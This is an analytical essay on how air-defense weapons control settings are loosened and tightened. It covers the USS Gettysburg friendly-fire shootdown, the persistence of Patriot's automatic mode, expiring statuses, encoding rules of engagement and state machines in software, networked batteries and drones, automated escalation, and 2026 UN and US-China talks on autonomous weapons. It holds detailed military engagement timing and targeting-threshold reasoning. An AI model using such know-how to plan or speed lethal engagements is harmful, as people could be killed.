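Both sides start from the same moment, such as the first mistaken launch. "Receive" means that the crew hears and understands the order, not just that the radio works. The times below are assumptions for two hypothetical crews:

| Step | Practiced crew | Confused crew |
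|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | 15 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Decide to stop | 10 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Transmit the order | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Receive it | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Act on it | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Total | 40 seconds | 250 seconds |

If the unit fires once a minute, the practiced crew stops it before the second shot, while the confused crew could let it fire four more missiles.

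The method of fire helps determine how much time there is to stop the next shot. A salvo leaves no chance to stop the second missile after seeing the first launch. The U.S. Army also describes ripple fire, in which shots follow at predetermined intervals, and "shoot-new target-shoot," in which the shooter moves to another target without waiting to see the result of the last shot. The second method is meant mainly for weapons like Stinger in heavy attacks. If the shooter fired at a friendly aircraft because of a fault that affects every track, the shooter may be aiming at another friendly aircraft before anyone has examined the first mistake.

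Removing a step can save more time than speeding up every step. On an Aegis ship, an officer who notices the error and can reach the fire inhibit key doesn't have to transmit an order or wait for someone to receive it. For the practiced crew, that would cut the total from 40 seconds to 30.

### USS Gettysburg

The Gettysburg shootdown lets us examine the return to a stricter setting separately from automatic fire, because people on the cruiser chose to launch both missiles. The ship was responsible for air defense for the USS Harry S. Truman carrier strike group. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and took no part in planning that night's attack on the Houthis in Yemen.

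The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. Citing it, Marine Corps Times reports that Link 16 went down for about three hours after the attacking jets took off on 21 December 2024. The Houthis responded sooner than the Navy expected, and the strike group reassigned some of the jets to defend against drones and missiles. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

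The radar plane overhead was also having trouble with its radar. The cruiser had to reduce its own radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The cruiser's IFF was faulty, but the operators on watch didn't know it, and they believed all the friendly aircraft were back on the carrier. Two F/A-18 Super Hornets on their way to land therefore appeared as unknown tracks, and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

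In the early hours of 22 December, local time, the Gettysburg fired an SM-2 missile at the first jet. The two aviators watched it climb and assumed it was aimed at a drone, until it turned toward them. They ejected just before it hit, and both survived. About a minute later the cruiser fired at the second jet, whose crew had seen the explosion. The pilot accelerated with his hand on the ejection handle, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire at it.

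Marine Corps Times places both launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the group had identified as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, gave no order to break engage, hold fire or cease fire for "almost five minutes" after the first report of an engagement.

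The strike group had about a minute to complete every step of the reversal and prevent the second launch. Almost five minutes was far too long, though even a good staff might have failed to do it in one. If the radio call came after the second launch, the lawyer's observation was the only early warning mentioned in that account, and the lawyer would have had only seconds to persuade someone with authority. While the missile was in flight, a quick hold fire order might still have saved the second jet, which probably survived because the pilot maneuvered and the missile's motor had burned out.

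The War Zone also reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. This is consistent with the battle watch captain's slow decision if the calls came from other people. In that case, someone had noticed the problem, decided to stop firing and sent the call, but the reversal failed at the last two steps, when the crew had to hear the call and act on it. A faster decision by the battle watch captain might have failed at the same point.

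The investigators found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to provide "forceful backup," the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that the investigators also thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the Gettysburg from firing at the second jet. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that superiors are obligated to override orders that could be wrong or dangerous.

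The criticism of the admiral is harsh if he first learned of the mistake at 11:25, but much fairer if it covers the hours before, when the group knew that the data link had failed and had changed the jets' mission. If he had asked then which aircraft were still in the air, he could have corrected the mistaken belief behind both shots. After the first launch, he would have needed luck as well as speed to correct it in time.

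*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), the Navy's summary, attributes the mistake to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup and poor cohesion, and doesn't mention the equipment. But a Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board," and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown. So although stopping the Gettysburg took minutes, other crews were exposed to some of the same danger for far longer, until the Navy fixed their software.

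A stricter weapons control status would probably not have saved the first jet. The crew believed that cruise missiles were attacking, and even weapons hold allows a crew to fire in self-defense. Semi-automatic mode could not have helped either, since people had approved the shots. Reliable IFF, a current list of aircraft still in flight, or a radio call to the jets would have addressed the misidentification.

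It is also unclear what saved the third aircraft. Someone on the cruiser may have become suspicious after two unusual engagements, or the track may have changed so that it looked less like a missile. It is conjecture, but if suspicion was the reason, the crew's hesitation acted as a check before any formal order did.

### Why a loose setting may outlast its purpose

Patriot's automatic mode is the clearest example of a loose setting that lasted. Crews used it against Scuds, and twelve years later other crews still relied on it in a war with few ballistic missiles. The practice continued without anyone having to decide each year to keep it.

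Looser settings may persist partly because officers expect more blame for failing to fire on an attacker than for a mistaken shot. The Navy reprimanded two officers after the Stark failed to fire, but it found that the captain of the Vincennes had acted prudently. Central Command punished no one for the F/A-18 shot down in 2003.

The Gettysburg case is harder to classify. Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong, but the Navy has kept its disciplinary measures secret. Military.com's *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over Command* (2025) describes Hodges as finishing his tour and handing over command at a ceremony at sea on 30 January 2025. Marine Corps Times writes that he was "relieved," a word the Navy also uses for an ordinary handover. By contrast, after a collision that hurt nobody, the Navy announced that it had removed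 the Truman's captain because it had lost confidence in his ability to command.

These cases fit the idea that missing an attacker is worse for a career, but they are few and differ in many other ways. They also show only what happened to officers afterward. Nobody has shown that fear of blame kept a particular battery on a loose setting.

The end of a threat is also harder to see than its beginning. A missile launch gives a commander an obvious reason to loosen a setting, but an empty screen after a raid may only mean that the next wave hasn't taken off yet. Business Insider reports that there was apparently some confusion on the Gettysburg over whether the Houthi attack had ended. A commander who waits to be sure may wait a long time, and each quiet hour can make the loose setting seem harmless.

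Crews may also be less able to work under the stricter setting once they stop practicing it. Hawley cites considerable evidence that people who only monitor an automated system are slower to detect an abnormal situation and take longer to resume control. They can also lose the skill of working by hand, as pilots do when they rely heavily on automatic flight controls. The Army made this worse for Patriot after 1991 by using less experienced crews and giving them less training.

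A Patriot crew returning from automatic to semi-automatic mode would probably be slow at first, although this is an inference from Hawley's evidence on automated systems in general, not from timings of such crews. An operator who switches modes in the middle of a raid has to approve shots before understanding the tracks, so the human check may be weak for several minutes after the switch. Crews could reduce that problem by working in semi-automatic mode regularly, and by switching back during a lull if they get one.

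Under doctrine, returning to a lower air defense warning may require approval from a superior who is busy elsewhere, but any commander may tighten the American rules of engagement without asking first.

### When Patriot lost its authority to fire

Commanders can also tighten a setting quickly and keep it tight for years. After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Army's Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific approval from its controllers. Hawley writes that this applied "even in self-defense," which made the restriction stricter than weapons hold.

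He thinks the decision effectively took Patriot "out of the fight," because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission to fire and get an answer. Permission, like a stop order, must arrive in time. If a request and its answer take 40 seconds, a battery with two minutes to spare can wait for approval, but one that learns of the missile late and has only 15 seconds cannot.

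Patriot did not launch again during the war, and Hawley notes that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. The restriction therefore did no measurable harm, but if one more missile had been aimed at a crowded base, people might now remember the decision as a disaster. It may have saved an aircrew, though two shootdowns are too few to predict whether there would have been another.

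A narrower restriction would have been hard to design. If the Air Force had let batteries keep their authority only against ballistic missiles, they could have repeated the mistake of 2 April, when the F/A-18 was shot down because of a false ballistic missile track. Returning them to semi-automatic mode would have required an operator's approval again, but the operators that day had become increasingly confident in the false track. The Air Force controllers had a wider picture of friendly flights, so their approval was a more independent check, if they could give it in time.

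According to Hawley, similar restrictions were still in force in 2017, and the Air Force kept engagement authority for every Patriot shot. The Joint Chiefs' doctrine, published three months later, gives a different example, in which missile units hold the authority to engage ballistic missiles and sector commanders or higher usually keep it for aircraft. Commanders may choose whether to use this arrangement, so the example doesn't prove Hawley wrong, but it suggests that the restriction had lasted longer than made sense for missile defense.

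Strict settings can therefore be as hard to reverse as loose ones. The United States encouraged captains to fire earlier after the attack on the USS Stark, and took authority away from Patriot crews after two mistaken shootdowns. Perhaps commanders tend to guard against the most recent disaster, whether it was a failure to fire or a mistaken shootdown. That would explain these cases better than a general drift toward looser settings, but the hypothesis rests on a handful of events.

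### Settings that expire

One remedy for forgotten settings is to give each loose setting an end time. A commander might order weapons free for 30 minutes, after which every battery would return to weapons tight unless it received a renewal. This would need little new doctrine, because the Joint Chiefs already let commanders declare a status for a particular area and time, and Army units that lose contact still make scheduled status changes.

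If weapons free status expires automatically, a battery returns to a stricter setting even when everyone forgets to order the change. Suppose 120 friendly flights an hour pass over a battery after a raid, and 1 percent of them appear unknown. If the battery stays at weapons free for eight hours by mistake, about ten unidentified friendly flights are at risk. With a 30-minute limit and no renewal, the status ends 15 minutes after the raid on average, and the expected number falls to 0.3.

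But renewals can fail. In an eight-hour raid, 60 batteries with a 30-minute limit would need 900 renewals. If one in 100 failed, batteries would return to weapons tight nine times during the attack. A two-hour limit would reduce that to about two times, but the looser status would then outlast the raid by an hour on average, exposing 1.2 unidentified friendly flights per battery. The better limit depends on whether a crew on weapons tight could still identify most attackers as hostile. If so, a lapse would do little harm, and a short limit makes sense.

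An enemy who learned the schedule could jam the radios just before a renewal. Officers might also start renewing out of habit, which would make the setting permanent again and add paperwork. Asking the officer to name the current threat in each renewal might help until that wording became routine too.

Expiry suits weapons control status better than engagement mode. If a battery dropped out of automatic mode during a saturation attack, missiles could arrive while the system waited for operators who thought it was still firing by itself. Mode changes that nobody commanded are also a known cause of mode confusion. The system would at least need to warn the crew well beforehand and delay the change during any engagement.

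None of this would have stopped the second missile from the Gettysburg, because an expiring status works over minutes or hours and the ship fired again after about one minute. A better remedy for such fast errors is to let anyone on watch stop the firing without first persuading a superior. A mistaken call to stop would delay the defense. If the delay lasted 20 seconds, a crew facing one subsonic missile with 75 seconds to spare could withstand it, but a crew facing a supersonic missile with 11 seconds could not. Commanders could give everyone the power to stop the firing while friendly jets are landing, and limit it when fast missiles are the main danger.

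When a commander takes back delegated authority, both headquarters may think they are in charge for a while, or neither may. The Joint Chiefs want the sender, the receiver and their subordinates to acknowledge both the temporary transfer of authority and its return. In their example, a control center on the ground hands a sector commander's role to a radar plane and later takes it back. A missile crew that missed the second message would keep asking the plane for permission to fire.

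## Settings for software and networked weapons

A crew given the order "weapons tight" can ask what counts as hostile that day. Before a program can follow the same order, someone must have turned "identified as hostile" into conditions that a computer can test.

### From "weapons tight" to a number

Suppose that identification software gives each track a score for how likely it is to be hostile, and that programmers write weapons tight like this:

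| Plain words | Machine condition | What someone decided in advance |
|---|---|---|
| "Hostile" | Score of at least 0.95 | How much worse a mistaken shot is than a missed attacker |
| "Identified" | Two types of sensor agree | Which sensors are unlikely to fail together |
| The evidence is current | Last update under 2 seconds old | How quickly evidence goes stale |
| "In accordance with current ROE" | The latest rule file is loaded | That the file matches what the commander meant |
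| "May" fire | Fire | That nobody will have a reason to wait |

Writing a weapons control order into software changes it most by turning permission to fire into an instruction to fire. A crew on weapons tight can identify an enemy and still wait, but a program in automatic mode launches as soon as a track meets every condition. Programmers can add reasons for the program to wait, but only ones they think of beforehand.

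The number 0.95 also contains a judgment about harm. Let *p* be the chance that a track is hostile, with *L* and *C* again the harm from a missed attacker and from a mistaken shootdown. Firing is better than waiting when *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

A threshold of 0.95 is therefore right only if a mistaken shootdown does 19 times as much harm as a missed attacker. If an attacker would kill eight people and only deaths count, the threshold should be 0.2 when the aircraft might instead be a friendly jet with two people aboard, and about 0.96 when it might be an airliner with 180. A crew can become more careful when it hears that airliners are flying again, but the program will keep using 0.95 until someone changes it.

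The score also depends on the mix of traffic. If engineers tuned the software on recordings in which half the tracks were hostile, but only one track in 1,000 is hostile where it is used, a track that scores 0.95 is hostile only about 2 percent of the time. Someone therefore has to set the program for the local mix of traffic.

"Hostile intent" is harder still, because it has no agreed measurable form. The *Sanremo Handbook* lists possible signs, such as closing to within weapon range and failing to answer a warning. Iran Air Flight 655 came close to the Vincennes and answered none of its calls, so a program that required only those two signs would have permitted the shot. A program that also required a descending attack profile would have held fire, because the ship's own recordings showed the airliner climbing. Fixed conditions can be safer than a frightened crew if whoever wrote them anticipated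 the situation. Otherwise, the program has the brittleness that Hawley found in Patriot's automatic logic.

Researchers have tried to encode such rules since the 2000s. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, proposed an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the targeting software and the weapon. It allows the weapon to fire only if one encoded rule requires the shot and no other rule forbids it. This addresses the word "may", but the governor still relies on the targeting software to identify the target.

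Computer scientists at the University of York and elsewhere have since developed a restricted language for rules of the form "when this happens, do that within a set time, unless an exception applies". Their software searches the rules for conflicts. In air defense, one rule might require a radio warning within ten seconds of an aircraft entering a zone, while another forbids transmitting during an attack. The software could find that conflict before a crew or program had to resolve it with an aircraft approaching. Their examples are mostly civilian, including a robot that helps people dress, so they don't show how the method would handle hostile intent.

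### A battery as a state machine

Designers can prevent some dangerous combinations of settings by treating a battery as a state machine, which has a fixed list of states and allowed changes between them. The example here has three states. In "safe", the battery tracks targets but cannot launch. In "approval", it launches only when an operator approves. In "automatic", it fires at ballistic missiles unless an operator objects.

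| Change | Who or what may trigger it | When the software refuses or delays it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe to approval | Battery crew | The crew has not confirmed the current weapons control status |
| Approval to automatic | The holder of engagement authority, with a second person confirming | The IFF equipment has failed its self-test, or a waiting track would draw fire at once |
| Automatic to approval | Anyone on watch | Never |
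| Any state to safe | Anyone on watch | Never |
| Automatic to approval after losing the link | The software, after warning the crew | An engagement is under way |

This design does not allow a direct change from safe to automatic. Under this design, the tactical director's order of 2 April 2003 to ready the launchers would have moved the batteries only from safe to approval, and an operator would still have had to approve the shot.

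Refusing to switch to automatic while a track is waiting has a serious drawback, because it would stop a crew from making the switch in the middle of a raid, when they may need it most. A better version might show the crew which tracks the battery would fire at immediately and have them confirm. A five-second confirmation would be manageable for a crew with 75 seconds to spare, but a crew with 11 would lose almost half its time.

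If anyone can return the battery to safe, someone may stop it by mistake, and the rule for a lost link gives an enemy a reason to jam it. Designers still have to make these choices, but a state machine requires them to do so before a crisis and to write them down.

After each change, the battery should report its new state to whoever ordered it and record the time, the sender, the old and new states and the tracks on display. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean news weekly 한겨레21, reports that a University of Nottingham representative at UN talks in September 2026 defined traceability similarly, as recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and actions. With such a log, investigators of a shootdown like the one in Kuwait could at least establish which settings were in force.

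### What a proof can cover

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design or program meets a written specification. It suits state machines because they are small. Suppose the three states combine with three weapons control statuses and four yes-or-no facts: whether the link works, whether the crew holds engagement authority, whether the IFF equipment is healthy and whether a track is waiting. That makes 144 combinations. With 12 possible commands in each, a checking program has 1,728 cases to examine, whereas testing every sequence of ten commands would take about 62 billion tests.

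The checker could prove that no sequence of commands takes the battery from safe to automatic without passing through approval, or that a stop command works in every state. Proving such things about a whole force is harder. If each of sixty batteries has 144 combinations, the number of joint combinations is 130 digits long, so engineers have to simplify, for example by treating identical batteries as interchangeable.

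Such a proof cannot establish that the software has identified a track correctly. A verified system could have shot down the Tornado without breaking a rule, because the software had misidentified the jet.

A proof also covers only the specification that people wrote. If they left out the possibility that a radio message arrives twice, the proof may not cover a battery that acts twice on one order to switch. It also cannot show that the second person thought about the decision before pressing "confirm".

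### One order to every battery

The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which reached initial operational capability in 2023, connects radars and launchers that used to work only within their own batteries. Soldiers at its command posts supervise engagements using a combined air picture, and a launcher can fire at a target that its own battery's radar has not detected.

A wider view of the airspace might have saved the Tornado, and comparing data from several radars could expose a false track that appears on only one. But if the network combines the data wrongly, the same error appears at every command post.

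Networks also change how errors in settings spread. Suppose commanders change the settings of 60 batteries one at a time, and each battery has a one in 100 chance of getting the wrong setting. On average 0.6 batteries will be wrong, and the chance that all 60 are wrong is practically zero. Now suppose one message changes all 60, with the same one in 100 chance of an error. The average is still 0.6, but there is now a one in 100 chance that every battery is wrong.

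The average does not show that difference. Neighboring batteries can cover a gap or notice odd behavior when only a few batteries are set wrong. If 60 are wrong, every returning pilot may face the same danger, or an attacker may meet no defense. The slow method also gives the tenth crew a chance to question an order that the first nine accepted.

Software companies limit this danger by sending an update to a few users first. A commander could similarly loosen the settings of three batteries, wait a minute and then change the rest. The delay matters because a cruise missile flying at 250 meters per second covers 15 kilometers in that minute. Staging makes most sense for planned changes and for loosening settings when friendly aircraft are nearby. A commander who needs to stop mistaken fire everywhere will want the change to reach every battery at once, even though a false stop order would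 also reach them all at once.

Networked weapons also need a rule for which commander's order takes precedence. Under the U.S. Air Force advisory, an area commander may delegate authority over warnings, weapons control status and fire control orders to the tactical level. The area commander may also take tactical control of any base's weapon that can defend theater-level targets. A launcher could therefore receive two valid-looking orders within a minute, one from the base and one from the theater. If the software follows whichever order arrives last, the launcher's setting could depend on a delay in a slow radio link.

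Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would extend the problem to the defense of a continent and to weapons in orbit. It grew out of President Trump's January 2025 order for an "Iron Dome for America", which called for interceptors in space that could hit missiles soon after launch. The order did not specify who would approve a shot. A solid-fuel intercontinental missile burns for about three minutes. If sensors need 45 seconds to detect it and calculate its course, and the interceptor needs 120 seconds to reach it, a person has 15 seconds to decide whether to fire. That may be enough for an officer who already has authority to fire, but it is unlikely to be enough for one who must first reach the president.

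At that height, the main worry is mistaking another country's space launch for an attack, rather than hitting friendly aircraft. A launch can look like an attack in its first minute, and shooting it down could start the war that the shield is meant to prevent. Advance notice of launches would therefore matter as much as IFF does for aircraft.

Weapons in a national shield that defend bases at home would also work under different rules from the same weapons overseas, so a battery shipped from Texas to Kuwait would need a new rule file as well as new maps. The Air Force advisory notes that, without an activated war plan or an order from national command, base commanders in the continental United States follow standing rules for the use of force or federal law. They may also have to coordinate with civilian agencies, which can add delay.

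### When a drone loses its link

Unlike a battery, a drone keeps moving after it loses contact. With some Ukrainian attack drones, a pilot picks a target on the video feed, and software then steers the drone for the final stretch even if jamming cuts the link. Because a person has approved the target, the drone resembles a guided missile that nobody can call back.

If a drone is allowed to choose a new target after losing contact, the approval covers a type of target and an area, and the person who gave it cannot know what the drone will find there. At 50 meters per second, a drone that searches for 20 minutes can end up 60 kilometers from where its operator last saw anything. A safe default might let a drone finish an approved attack but forbid it to begin another. An enemy could exploit that rule by jamming early, which gives armed forces under heavy jamming a reason to let their drones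 choose new targets.

### When automated forces react to each other

Two automated forces could also loosen their settings in response to each other. Suppose one country readies ten launchers for a test, and each side's program responds whenever the other side readies more. If each program readies eight launchers for every ten on the other side, the responses shrink and die out. If each readies 12 for every ten, the tenth response involves 62 launchers. Programs that respond in five seconds would reach that point in 50 seconds. Officers who take ten minutes over each response would need an hour and 40 minutes, long enough for the two governments to talk.

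Both programs could be following their rules correctly. The trouble comes from how the two sets of rules interact, which neither country can test because it doesn't have the other's software. Each country can limit its own automatic responses and require a person to approve anything beyond that limit. A government that fears a surprise attack may resist, since the limit could leave its launchers unready when the missiles arrive.

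De-escalation is harder because neither side can see the other return to semi-automatic mode. A program that reacts to visible signs of readiness would respond to the other side's first alarming steps but miss some of the reassuring ones.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame in which RAND, an American research organization, explored such a crisis. The players managed a future confrontation in East Asia with many autonomous weapons. They changed how autonomously their forces operated to signal resolve, and the speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. One game with imagined weapons can show that this is plausible, but not how likely it is. People in a real crisis would face real consequences, and might be more cautious or more frightened than the players.

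Setting a force to fire automatically may look like a convincing threat because the commander gives up some control. But it works as a signal only if the opponent learns of the change and believes it. If a false track appears in the meantime, the force could fire and turn the signal into an attack.

### What governments have agreed

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts working under a UN convention on conventional weapons adopted a report on lethal autonomous weapons. It describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by its human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, while the adopted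 text requires only that they operate together. In a network, Sari writes, the sensor that finds a target and the node that confirms it can change from one engagement to the next, so it isn't always possible to say in advance which parts make up the weapon.

The report also calls for control and human judgment. In the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that states should decide the "specific forms and methods of such control" for themselves. Türkiye had already said, in another United Nations transcript, that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct human control.

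In the same session, the group's chair explained that the characterization depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, Patriot would probably meet the definition even in semi-automatic mode, because it also has an automatic mode that can kill a pilot. As a result, the definition is hard to evade but does not distinguish a battery that waits for approval to fire from one that doesn't.

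An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), came much closer to specifying settings. It asked states to limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a system could undertake by itself. An air defense officer would recognize these limits as separate statuses for different targets, an end time, a zone and a cap on shots. The draft also asked that people be able to deactivate the system in time, or that the system have a mechanism such as self-destruction. It gave no numbers, though, and used "should" for all these measures.

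According to 한겨레21, the final report dropped the cap on engagements and a provision against changing targets or mission parameters without human approval. It also dropped a requirement that systems be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross had urged states to keep that requirement. Russia, India and Israel had objected that terms such as "traceability" were unclear, but that is a better reason to define the terms, as the Nottingham representative did, than to delete them.

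The Red Cross also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships. For air defense, that would resemble allowing automatic mode only against missiles and military aircraft. The rule would forbid automatic attacks on airliners, but it would protect an airliner only if the software recognized it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless judged the adopted text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

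Those negotiations did not begin. On 21 November a review conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and that a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed in the last hours. The convention's 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Since they decide by consensus, any of them can block a binding rule on settings.

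The United States and China reached a broader understanding when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that same week. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made by "SI", the administration's term for AI. He also said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

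Bessent's two phrases would affect air defense differently. If people must be involved in every decision, each launch might need approval, though a government could argue that an operator with a veto counts as involved. If the rule covers only major actions, it probably excludes a single shot at an incoming missile, even if the target is actually a misidentified airliner. Neither the UN report nor the US-China understanding appears to set a weapons control status, an engagement mode or a minimum time for a person to decide. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, with one operator watching the screen, could plausibly comply with both.
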